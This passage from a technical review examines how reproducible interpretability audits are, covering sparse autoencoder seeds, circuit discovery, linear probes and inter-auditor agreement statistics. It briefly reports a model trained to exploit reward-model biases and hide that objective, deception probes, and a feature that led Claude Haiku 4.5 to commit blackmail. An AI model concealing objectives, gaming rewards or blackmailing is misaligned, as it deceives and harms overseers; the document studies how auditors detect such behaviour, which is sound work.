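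With the same bound of 0.25, the faster check predicted the wrong outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. At layer 6 of DINOv2, it took about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for the full test. But it can't completely replace the full test. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on a fresh set of images, because the later layers had magnified a small difference.

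These are image models, and the SAEs at layer 6 of DINOv2 averaged 552 active latents per token, far more than most SAEs for language models. That may be why so few pairs passed there. The test is also strict for an audit, because it compares the whole output, while an auditor may only need to know whether one behaviour changes.

### When the seed changes a causal result

*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows how much the seed can matter for one particular behaviour. The paper examines AION-1, a model that takes in telescope images along with data that survey software has derived from them. One of its inputs is a map of where the software detected an object. Shifting this map by 25 pixels, without changing the image, typically changed the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by 79 percent.

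Kendiukhov then tried to restore the lost brightness estimate by changing the model's activations. For each of 15 BatchTopK dictionaries, he combined the latents that fired much more with a correct map than with a shifted one into a single direction. He added this direction to the activations at one layer and measured what share of the lost estimate it restored.

| Direction added | Share restored |
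|---|---|
| Random direction | 13.4% |
| 15 dictionaries, lowest to highest | 26.0% to 74.7% |
| 15 dictionaries, median | 52.2% |
| Difference between average activations | 64.3% |

Three of the dictionaries differed only in their seed. Each had 2,048 latents, with 32 active at a time. They restored 62.8, 63.9 and 45.5 percent. Simply subtracting one average activation from another restores 64.3 percent, so an auditor using either of the first two dictionaries would have concluded that it worked about as well as subtraction, while an auditor using the third would have concluded that it worked much worse.

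Choosing the dictionary with the best reconstruction would not have helped. That dictionary restored 53.5 percent. The one that restored the most was worse than average at reconstruction, and only 10.5 percent of its latents ever fired.

The 18-point range is the largest that Kendiukhov found at any of three dictionary sizes, with three seeds at each, and it concerns one behaviour of one model. All 15 dictionaries beat the random direction, so they all support the weaker conclusion that some latents carry information about the map. How much control those latents gave depended on the seed.

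In a small audit of GPT-2, the finding about behaviour was likewise solid, but the explanation of it was unreliable. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave the model 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which the object was "the keys", but on 19 of the other 255. Of the 24,576 latents in a public SAE, the one most strongly associated with failure had a label about cryptographic keys.

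Removing the latent lowered GPT-2's accuracy on the "keys" sentences from 6.7 to 4.4 percent. This result doesn't support the explanation that GPT-2 answered incorrectly because it represented the wrong kind of key.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi then repeated the analysis on the same SAE with five seeds, which changed the sentences they sampled. The failure rate on "keys" sentences stayed between 75 and 93 percent, but the cryptography latent ranked first in only one of the five runs. The latents that replaced it had all been in the original top five, with nearly the same effect sizes, so near ties had changed order. An auditor's list of the top five latents would have been easier to reproduce than a report of the top latent alone.

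### Can label scores identify reliable features?

An auditor might hope to avoid these problems by working only with latents whose labels score well. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a latent's score is stable enough for that. They kept the latents fixed and changed one step of the labelling process at a time, on Pythia-160M and the larger model Apertus-8B. They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation:

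ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

An ICC of 1 means that each latent always gets the same score. An ICC near 0 means that the scores show almost no consistent difference between latents. By convention, anything below 0.5 is poor. The table shows the results for detection and fuzzing, the two tests in which a language model uses a label to pick out activating passages or tokens.

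| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Text corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Some sensitivity to the corpus is reasonable, because a latent for computer code may have little to respond to in Wikipedia. Sensitivity to the random draw of passages has no such justification. On detection and two other scores, the ten best latents under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as two random lists of ten would. With around 250 latents to choose from, such lists share 0.4 latents on average. An auditor who picked the ten best-labelled latents for close study could therefore get an almost completely different set after drawing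 new passages.

Average scores don't show how much the scores for individual latents change. Across four corpora, the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. Comparing the labels doesn't reveal these changes either, because scores changed a great deal even when the labels kept nearly the same meaning. Two auditors may therefore agree on what a latent responds to but disagree about whether its label is good enough to use.

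The figures are approximate, since each comparison covered between 100 and 267 latents, and a single model did all the scoring.

Label scores give some information about stability. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, perfect detection scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. But a good score is only weak evidence that a particular feature is stable. Of roughly 1,600 unstable features in one dictionary, at least 1,020 had labels that scored above 0.7. That threshold is also lenient, because each score came from only 14 passages, split unevenly between activating and non-activating ones, so a model that gave the same answer every time could have passed.

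### Can benchmarks identify reliable dictionaries?

SAEBench is the most widely used test suite for whole dictionaries. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran its tests five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the seed of the test, so all of the variation in the results is noise.

The probing tests measure how well a classifier can predict a property of the text from a few latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one that confuses profession with gender, and measures how much removing the latents most associated with gender reduces the bias. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether removing the latents for one category damages only that category's classifier.

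| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automatic labels | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing with 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the smallest difference between two single-run scores that one can be 95 percent confident isn't noise, about 3.93 times the standard deviation. For TPP with 50 latents, that difference is nearly as large as the score itself. The automatic-label score is steady because it averages over many latents, which fits the finding that averages are stable even though the scores of single latents change.

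Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three seeds, to see whether the tests could identify the best version. On nine of the 34 measures, a different version won with each seed. The versions differed by clearly more than chance on only seven measures, four of which measured reconstruction. If someone had trained each version once and chosen the winner on one of the other measures, that choice would have depended mostly on the seed.

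A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin checked three kinds of test on artificial data with known features. Probing tracked the true quality of the dictionaries fairly well. A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. On Gemma 2 2B, some SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on. Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, and thinks the best probing test is reliable partly because it uses many more datasets.

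### What untrained networks show

Label scores can also be similar whether or not the underlying model has been trained, a problem that more careful sampling would not solve. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights were still random. Across a wide range of model sizes, these SAEs often had label and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs for the trained models.

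A random network has learned nothing for its latents to reveal. An SAE can still find latents that respond to particular words, probably because even a random network receives a different vector for each token. A label that names the word will be accurate, but it describes the input text rather than anything useful the network does with it. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks and measures of how abstract a feature is.

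Stability across seeds does distinguish a trained model from a random one, at least on GPT-2, where stability fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues gave the model random weights. An auditor could therefore learn more from training a second dictionary with a different seed than from a second round of label scoring. But a stable result can still be wrong, because training can push every run towards the same mistake, as it does with feature absorption.

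### Rare behaviour and average effects

The finding that unstable features contribute little is an average over ordinary text, but audits often concern things that rarely appear in ordinary text. Suppose a feature fires on one token in a million, and removing it raises the model's loss on that token by 5, a very large increase. The average loss rises by only 0.000005. No masking test of the kind used on GPT-2 would detect this, yet the feature might determine what the model does in the one situation the auditor cares about. Explained variance has the same limitation.

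Rare features also tend to drop out of the other tests. Van der Ben and colleagues drew their examples from 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens. A feature that fires once per million tokens would probably not appear in that sample. When they required exactly ten activating examples for each feature, they lost 51 percent of the features on Apertus. Li tested only features that were active on at least 8 images in each of two sets of 500.

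Some indirect evidence suggests that unstable features could matter. Rare latents tend to match worst across seeds, and Song and colleagues say that researchers who rely on consistency scores might overlook things such as infrequent behaviours. Some reproducible features drift towards less reproducible directions during further training, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction. The "desperation" feature that made Claude Haiku 4.5 commit blackmail shows that a single feature can be decisive in one scenario, although Anthropic didn't test whether it would reappear in another dictionary.

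None of these experiments measured how much unstable features contribute to a dangerous behaviour. A direct test would remove the unstable features only on prompts that trigger such a behaviour, and repeat this with several independently trained dictionaries. The GPT-2 results suggest that an auditor who discards unstable features before searching will mostly lose detectors for fragments of words. But the auditor could also lose the one latent that matters for the dangerous behaviour, and tests on ordinary text would not reveal the loss.

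## Are circuits, probes and other methods less sensitive to arbitrary choices?

An auditor who doubts an SAE's dictionary can use linear probes or circuit analysis instead. Linear probes depend far less on the random seed than SAEs do, but their results change with the labelled examples used to train them. Circuit analysis, which traces the computation behind one behaviour, can give very different results depending on which of many reasonable methods the researcher chooses.

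### Finding a circuit by patching

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers think produces one behaviour. They draw the network as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads (which move information between tokens) and MLPs. An edge joins two nodes if one reads what the other has written to the residual stream. The circuit is a subset of this graph that connects the input to the output.

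The most studied circuit is the one in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary".

Researchers look for the components that matter by activation patching. They run the model on a normal ("clean") prompt and save its activations, then run it on a corrupted prompt with other names. Finally, they run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of one component, k, with the saved one. In Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, the score compares the two corrupted runs:

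score(k) = F(corrupted run with k patched) − F(corrupted run)

F measures the behaviour, often as the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the right and wrong names. Suppose F is 3.0 on the clean prompt, 0.2 on the corrupted one and 1.4 after patching one attention head. The head's score is 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2, which is 43 percent of the 2.8 lost through corruption.

To test a finished circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. This is the circuit's faithfulness.

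### One small network, thousands of explanations

Many different circuits can be perfectly faithful to the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly.

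They then interpreted each circuit by treating its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. The average circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543. Working in the other direction, they took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for them inside the network. Both matched its internal states perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto its neurons.

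As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so a language model that performs many tasks may be less ambiguous than these toy networks. But where several interpretations remain, more data won't narrow them down, because they all fit the network equally well.

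### The ablation is part of the question

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same IOI circuit with different ablation methods. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovered 87 percent of the full model's logit difference when they replaced the output of each node outside the circuit with that node's average over similar prompts. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, the median score was well over 100 percent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they used activations from another prompt instead of an average, or ablated at every token position.

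Even the order of averaging can change a circuit's faithfulness score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences across prompts and then dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a faithfulness of 85 percent. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75 and 500 percent, which average to 288 percent.

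Some of these choices change what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. The program computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge in the transformer carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the edge seems unnecessary, but setting the activation to zero destroys the position information, so the edge seems essential. Three automatic search methods all recovered the reference circuit perfectly when it was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search. Two auditors who disagreed about this edge could resolve their disagreement by agreeing on which ablation to use.

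### How much do automatically discovered circuits vary?

Patching every edge separately is slow, so researchers often estimate the scores from gradients. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested one popular gradient-based method, EAP-IG, on three tasks and three language models. They resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times and ran EAP-IG on each sample to find a circuit. Pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard index (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either) of 0.56. For two circuits of 100 edges each, that would mean about 72 shared edges.

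Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. In one task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. On Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, one configuration produced a circuit with 28 edges and another produced one with 10, and the two shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). The configurations differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in what they patched in. The circuits' answers differed from the full model's on 19 and 20 percent of prompts, so an auditor comparing error rates would have almost no reason to prefer either circuit.

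Better methods and more data can remove some of this variation. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits in image models became steadily more stable as the dataset grew. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed how EAP-IG weights its gradients, which made its circuits at least as stable under resampling as before, and often more stable. Circuits made of whole nodes also repeat well. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), their Jaccard index across three seeds was between 0.80 and 0.92, although nodes overlap by chance more easily than edges because a model has far fewer of them. The faithfulness of these circuits still depended on the test. They all scored at least 0.91 on a patching test, but between 0.24 and 1.00 when everything outside the circuit was set to zero.

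Prompt wording may be a harder problem. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found circuits for individual prompts in GPT-2 small. These circuits formed two groups by prompt template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found an average Jaccard index of 0.80 when they paraphrased prompts, but they derived their circuits from scores averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between templates.

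### Do different circuits mean different conclusions?

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how far such choices change an auditor's conclusion. The study tested 15,840 combinations of options for seven choices, all from published code, on the IOI task. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers contribute most and how many components are involved. The statements differed for 73 percent of pairs of circuits. The most common statement, from 41 percent of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28 percent, attributed it to a few components in late layers.

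| What everyone agrees on | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 73.1% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric for the behaviour | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with statements that name only the layers | 27.1% |

Fixing the seed, and with it the prompts, barely increases agreement because the other choices cause so much disagreement. This result therefore doesn't show that the choice of prompts is harmless. The exact percentages also depend on an uneven sample, since more than half of the combinations produced no circuit and 52 percent of the rest came from a single metric.

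Different circuits can perform the same function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits had different edges, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most token groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Comparing only the edges would have suggested several mechanisms, but the functional tests found no reliable evidence of more than one.

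Mahale's circuits look less interchangeable, with almost no agreement beyond chance on which prompts they got right. But about a third of them had only ten edges, and circuits of that size were right about 51 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing between two names. The largest circuits agreed on 92 percent of prompts. Mahale also varied the search method, while Bayat Makou and colleagues kept it fixed. Differences between circuits are therefore more likely to be harmless when two auditors use the same method on different prompts than when they use different methods.

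### A dispute about how networks combine permutations

Researchers who follow the same procedure can still arrive at different explanations, because they have to interpret what they find. The best-known dispute concerns small networks trained on group operations. In one such task, a network receives two ways of reordering five items and must output the reordering, out of 120, that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

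*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the networks combine reorderings by multiplying matrices. The matrices come from representation theory, which assigns one to each reordering so that the product of two matrices is the matrix of the combined reordering. The paper supported this account by analyzing the weights and outputs and by running ablations.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the simple case of tracking whether a reordering is odd or even. Instead, they found that the inputs to most neurons took only a few values, which corresponded to sets of reorderings called cosets. One such set contains every reordering that sends item 1 to position 5. A neuron for that set fires only when the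 answer is outside it, and enough neurons of this kind rule out every wrong answer. To test this account, they changed the networks. For example, when they replaced the ReLU function with the absolute value, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, as they would expect if the account were right.

Both papers passed peer review. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found that each had described a real property of the same weights but had missed how the neurons work together. The networks use the matrices together with a small set of vectors, which the matrices only rearrange. This structure produces both the matrix pattern and the cosets.

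They tested each explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each of 100 networks without trying every input. With the coset explanation, the proven minimum was zero for every network. With the combined explanation, it was at least 95 percent for 45 networks, and the proof took about a third of the time needed to try every input. For roughly half of the networks, the combined explanation gave no guarantee, and many of these networks did not fit the explanation.

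Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier interventions on a network that they knew the coset explanation could not describe, and the results still supported the explanation. Two auditors could therefore each cite a successful causal test as evidence for an incomplete explanation.

### Why the seed hardly matters for a linear probe

Linear probes avoid much of this ambiguity because they answer a narrower question: can a weighted sum of the activations separate two kinds of labelled example? The usual probe is a logistic regression. With activations xᵢ and labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, training minimises

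L(w, b) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where w is the probe's direction, b is an offset and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Unlike an SAE's loss, this loss is convex. If two different directions tied for the lowest loss, the direction halfway between them would have an even lower one, so there can be only one best direction. Any seed leads to it if training runs long enough on the same examples.

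The seed often also determines which examples are used for training and which for testing. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) varied the seed in this way for probes that detect whether a model's answer is correct. In ten of eleven models, the standard deviation across seeds was below 0.02 in AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) found standard deviations of up to 0.064 in accuracy for probes of syntax, but its accuracies are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of only 48 examples. A single changed answer would then move the accuracy by about two percentage points.

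*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that extracting the activations again on different hardware changes its results by no more than about 0.02 AUROC.

### Probes depend on their examples

Probes trained on different examples can have quite different directions. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes on separate sets of 500 comments, and their average cosine similarity was 0.25. The differences must come mostly from the data. The paper partly attributes them to local minima, but logistic regression has no suboptimal local minima.

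Probes with different directions may still give similar answers. Suppose activations consist of two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and two probes have directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). The cosine similarity of the directions is −0.8, yet the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.998, because the second number, which the probes weight in opposite ways, hardly varies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) weights the cosine by the variation in the test data, which makes it equal to the correlation between the scores. This weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in how well truthfulness probes worked on other kinds of data, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. Auditors should therefore compare their probes' scores on the same texts as well as their directions.

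Probes can also use many different directions to detect the same concept. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for deception, removed its direction from the activations and repeated the process. They found about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one. Two auditors could therefore detect deception with different directions, and removing one auditor's direction from the model would leave the other's in place.

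The largest measured changes come from the choice of training or test data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), probes that detect high-stakes conversations scored between 0.885 and 0.996 on data like their training set, but every probe's score fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on a different dataset. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) varied several settings for deception probes, including the pair of prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive when producing the training examples. The prompts explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7 percent for the layer, 2.5 percent for the set of facts and 0.6 percent for the choice of tokens.

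The choice of layer and token position can matter more when the options differ more. Boxo and colleagues found that deception probes performed close to chance in early layers and best in the middle ones, where some exceeded 90 percent accuracy. The high-stakes probes that read only the last token scored about 0.69 on the new dataset, while one that averaged over all tokens scored 0.77. The deception study mostly compared different ways of selecting several tokens, which may be why the choice of tokens made so little difference there.

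Auditors using the same probe can still reach different verdicts if they choose different thresholds. Suppose the probe scores 40 of 1,000 transcripts above 0.5 and 6 of those above 0.9. One auditor could report 40 suspicious transcripts and another 6. The probe's AUROC would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on how the probe ranks the transcripts.

### Attribution graphs and descriptions in words

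A probe can find only what its training examples define, but newer tools let an auditor start from a prompt instead. One of these tools, the attribution graph, shows how the latents active on a prompt contribute to each other and to the model's answer. Researchers build the graph from the latents of a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input, and a cross-layer transcoder also predicts the outputs of later MLPs.

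Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied circuit tracing to GPT-2 small on the task of completing a war's end date. Earlier researchers had found neurons that promote years after the start date and suppress years before it. The graph from circuit tracing contained latents for large numbers, but the highest-ranked one mostly promoted late years regardless of the start date, so it could promote 62 even when the war had started in 90.

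The choice of prompt probably influenced which latents appeared. Goodfire built the graph from a single prompt with the start year 1711, and one of its latents contributed only for start years ending in 06 to 14. A prompt with 1780 would presumably have revealed other latents. Goodfire also analysed only one trained transcoder, so the experiment can't show how much a new seed would change the graph. There is good reason to check this, because transcoders, like SAEs, learn a dictionary from random starting weights.

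Models trained to describe activations in words, such as those Anthropic used in its Opus 4.6 audit, don't give the auditor a fixed list of latents. But retraining such a model with a new seed could change its descriptions, and if it samples its words, it can describe the same activation differently each time. An auditor could separate these effects by running one model repeatedly on the same activation, then comparing several copies trained from different seeds. Agreement between copies would still be weak evidence if they could all guess the description from the surrounding text.

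Probes are the easiest of these tools to reproduce, as long as auditors share their examples and settings. The tools that could reveal something unexpected either have shown large differences between runs, as SAEs have, or have much less evidence of repeatability.

| Method | Choices that move the result | Size of the effect | Must the auditor know what to look for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Seed, dictionary size, sparsity, training text | From under 2% to over 90% of latents shared across seeds | No |
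| Circuit discovery | Metric, ablation, circuit size, prompts | Average edge overlap of 0.56 with redrawn prompts; different statements for 73% of pairs when all choices vary | Yes, a specific behaviour and prompts that show it |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples, instructions, layer, tokens, threshold | Usually under 0.02 AUROC across seeds; drops of 0.20 to 0.28 on one new dataset | Yes, with labelled examples |
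| Attribution graph | Prompt, and probably the transcoder's seed and settings | Some latents matter only for prompts close to the original; effect of the seed not established | Only a prompt worth explaining |
| Description in words | Probably the training seed, sampling and the question asked | Not established | No, but the auditor must choose which activations to read |

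## How is agreement between auditors measured, and what have audit experiments shown?

Differences between dictionaries, circuits or probes matter to an audit only if they change its verdict. The direct test is to have several auditors examine the same model and compare their reports. Measurement science has well-tested methods for measuring such agreement, but few AI audits have used them. Most experiments with several auditors or repeated runs have measured how often the audit succeeded, so readers have to calculate agreement from the counts.

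### Repeatability and reproducibility

Laboratories that test water or steel have the same problem when two of them get different results from the same sample. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, the first part of the standard ISO 5725, distinguishes trueness from precision. Trueness is how close the average of many results is to the true or accepted value, and precision is how close the results are to each other. A method can be precise without being true, for example when every dictionary misses the same feature.

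Repeatability and reproducibility are the two extremes of precision. Repeatability is the agreement between results when everything that influences the measurement stays the same, and reproducibility is the agreement when some or all of those influences change. For reproducibility, the international vocabulary of metrology, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), includes different locations, operators and measuring systems, and the systems may follow different procedures. Under the vocabulary, people should also state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

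That advice matters for SAEs because "the same conditions" could mean several things. A team that analyses one dictionary twice keeps the seed fixed, so it could truthfully report excellent repeatability for a latent that no other dictionary contains. A team that retrains the dictionary from a new seed before its second analysis has changed an influential condition, so its result lies somewhere between the two extremes.

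An interlaboratory study measures both extremes at once. ISO's basic model treats a single result y as a sum of three parts:

y = m + B + e

Here m is the general mean for the sample, B is the bias of the particular laboratory, and e is the random error of the particular measurement. In the design that ISO (2025) sets out in the standard's second part, each laboratory measures the same sample several times. If each makes n measurements, the variances are

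repeatability variance: s_r² = average of the variances within each laboratory

between-laboratory variance: s_L² = variance of the laboratory means − s_r²/n

reproducibility variance: s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

The second line subtracts s_r²/n because an average of n measurements still contains some random error.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, three audit teams each make two estimates of the percentage of transcripts in which a model internally treats the situation as a test.

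| Team | First run | Second run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| B | 50 | 54 | 52 |
| C | 42 | 46 | 44 |

The variance within each team is 8, so the repeatability standard deviation is √8, or 2.8 percentage points. The team means have a variance of 28. Subtracting 8/2 leaves a between-team variance of 24. Adding the within-team variance of 8 gives 32, so the reproducibility standard deviation is √32, or 5.7 points. Results from different teams therefore differ about twice as much as results from one team, and a reader who saw only team A's two runs would underestimate the uncertainty by half. Three quarters of the variance is between teams, so more runs per team would hardly reduce it, but a more detailed shared procedure might.

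### Kappa for yes-or-no verdicts

ISO 5725 covers only results on a continuous scale, such as percentages, so it doesn't apply to a verdict such as "this model has a hidden objective". For yes-or-no verdicts, the simplest measure is the share of models on which two auditors agree. That share can be high by chance, especially if both auditors nearly always say no.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

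κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and a and b are the shares of models that each auditor flags. The chance agreement p_e is the agreement expected if both auditors flagged models at random at those rates. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals chance agreement.

Suppose two auditors examine 100 models. Both flag the same 2, each flags 4 that the other doesn't, and neither flags the remaining 90. They agree on 92 percent of the models, but they would agree on 88.7 percent by chance, so kappa is only 0.29. If they both flagged 46 models, both cleared 46 and disagreed on 8, they would still agree on 92 percent, but chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa 0.84.

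Real judges show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), three judges gave exactly the same score on 81 percent of the ratings in one set, but a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses averaged only 0.26 across pairs of judges. Most of the scores were near the top of the scale, which made chance agreement high.

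A high kappa can also be misleading. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had three language models sort the outcomes of 90 items into four categories. GPT-4.1 put 25 under "answered", while the other two models used that category two and four times. Those two agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71, but with GPT-4.1 at 0.34 and 0.20. The paper suggests the two may have shared a cautious default. Auditors who share a habit of clearing doubtful models could also reach a high kappa.

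### Agreement can fall when detection improves

Now suppose that a model does have a hidden objective, and that one feature would reveal it. Each newly trained dictionary contains that feature with probability p, independently of the others. An auditor with k dictionaries finds the objective if at least one of them contains the feature, so the detection rate is

d = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Two auditors with separate dictionaries agree if both find the objective or both miss it:

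agreement = d² + (1 − d)²

| p | Dictionaries per auditor | Detection rate | Both find it | Both miss it | Agreement | Kappa on a mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 30% | 9% | 49% | 58% | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 97% | 94.4% | 0.1% | 94.5% | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 90.5% | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 40% | 16% | 36% | 52% | 0.25 |

When p is 0.05 and each auditor trains one dictionary, the auditors agree about 90 percent of the time, nearly always because both have missed the objective. If each trains ten dictionaries, each auditor is eight times as likely to find the objective, but their agreement falls to 52 percent. Judging by agreement alone would favor the single dictionary, so studies that report agreement should also report the detection rate.

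If the auditors examined only this one model, kappa would be 0 at every detection rate, because their errors are independent and they would agree exactly as often as expected by chance. Kappa becomes informative once the test set also includes clean models. The last column assumes equal numbers of clean models and models like this one, with no false alarms. Kappa then equals d/(2 − d), which rises with the detection rate d.

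The value of 0.05 is realistic for some features, since about a tenth of those in one set of GPT-2 dictionaries had a reappearance probability that low. An auditor would need 45 dictionaries to have a 90 percent chance of finding such a feature, compared with seven for a feature with a reappearance probability of 0.30. The calculation also assumes that auditors always recognise the feature when their dictionary contains it. Under this assumption, auditors who share one dictionary always agree, but they still detect the 0.05 feature only 5 percent of the time.

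### Four teams and one hidden objective

To measure how often auditors find problems, researchers need models whose problems they already know. In an auditing game, one group creates such a model by planting a problem in it, and auditors who don't know what the problem is try to find it.

In the best-known auditing game, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave four human teams a model that had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One such bias was scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate. The model was then trained to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

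Three of the four teams found the objective, a detection rate of 75 percent. Of the six possible pairs of teams, three agreed because both teams had found the objective, and three disagreed, so the agreement rate was 50 percent. Both figures are very uncertain. With only four teams, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 95 percent. The teams also had different access to the model, so differences in access, skill, or luck could explain their disagreement.

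The game was unusually favourable to some methods. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the paper on the game, reports that the model was trained partly on invented documents about the reward-model biases. According to *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, an auditor who finds one of those documents, or gets the model to repeat one, immediately learns most of the answer. The SAE in the original interpretability audit was also trained on the documents. Auditors of an ordinary model could not count on having text that describes the problem they are looking for.

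Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, using the same documents but a simpler method for the later training. They then tested two techniques that had been used on the original model. Having the model write the user's next message had revealed information about the biases in 1.2 percent of samples, and having it continue a description of an assistant's strange behaviour had done so in 11.4 percent. Both techniques almost never worked on the rebuilt model. Two auditors using the same black-box method could therefore reach different verdicts on two models that share a planted objective.

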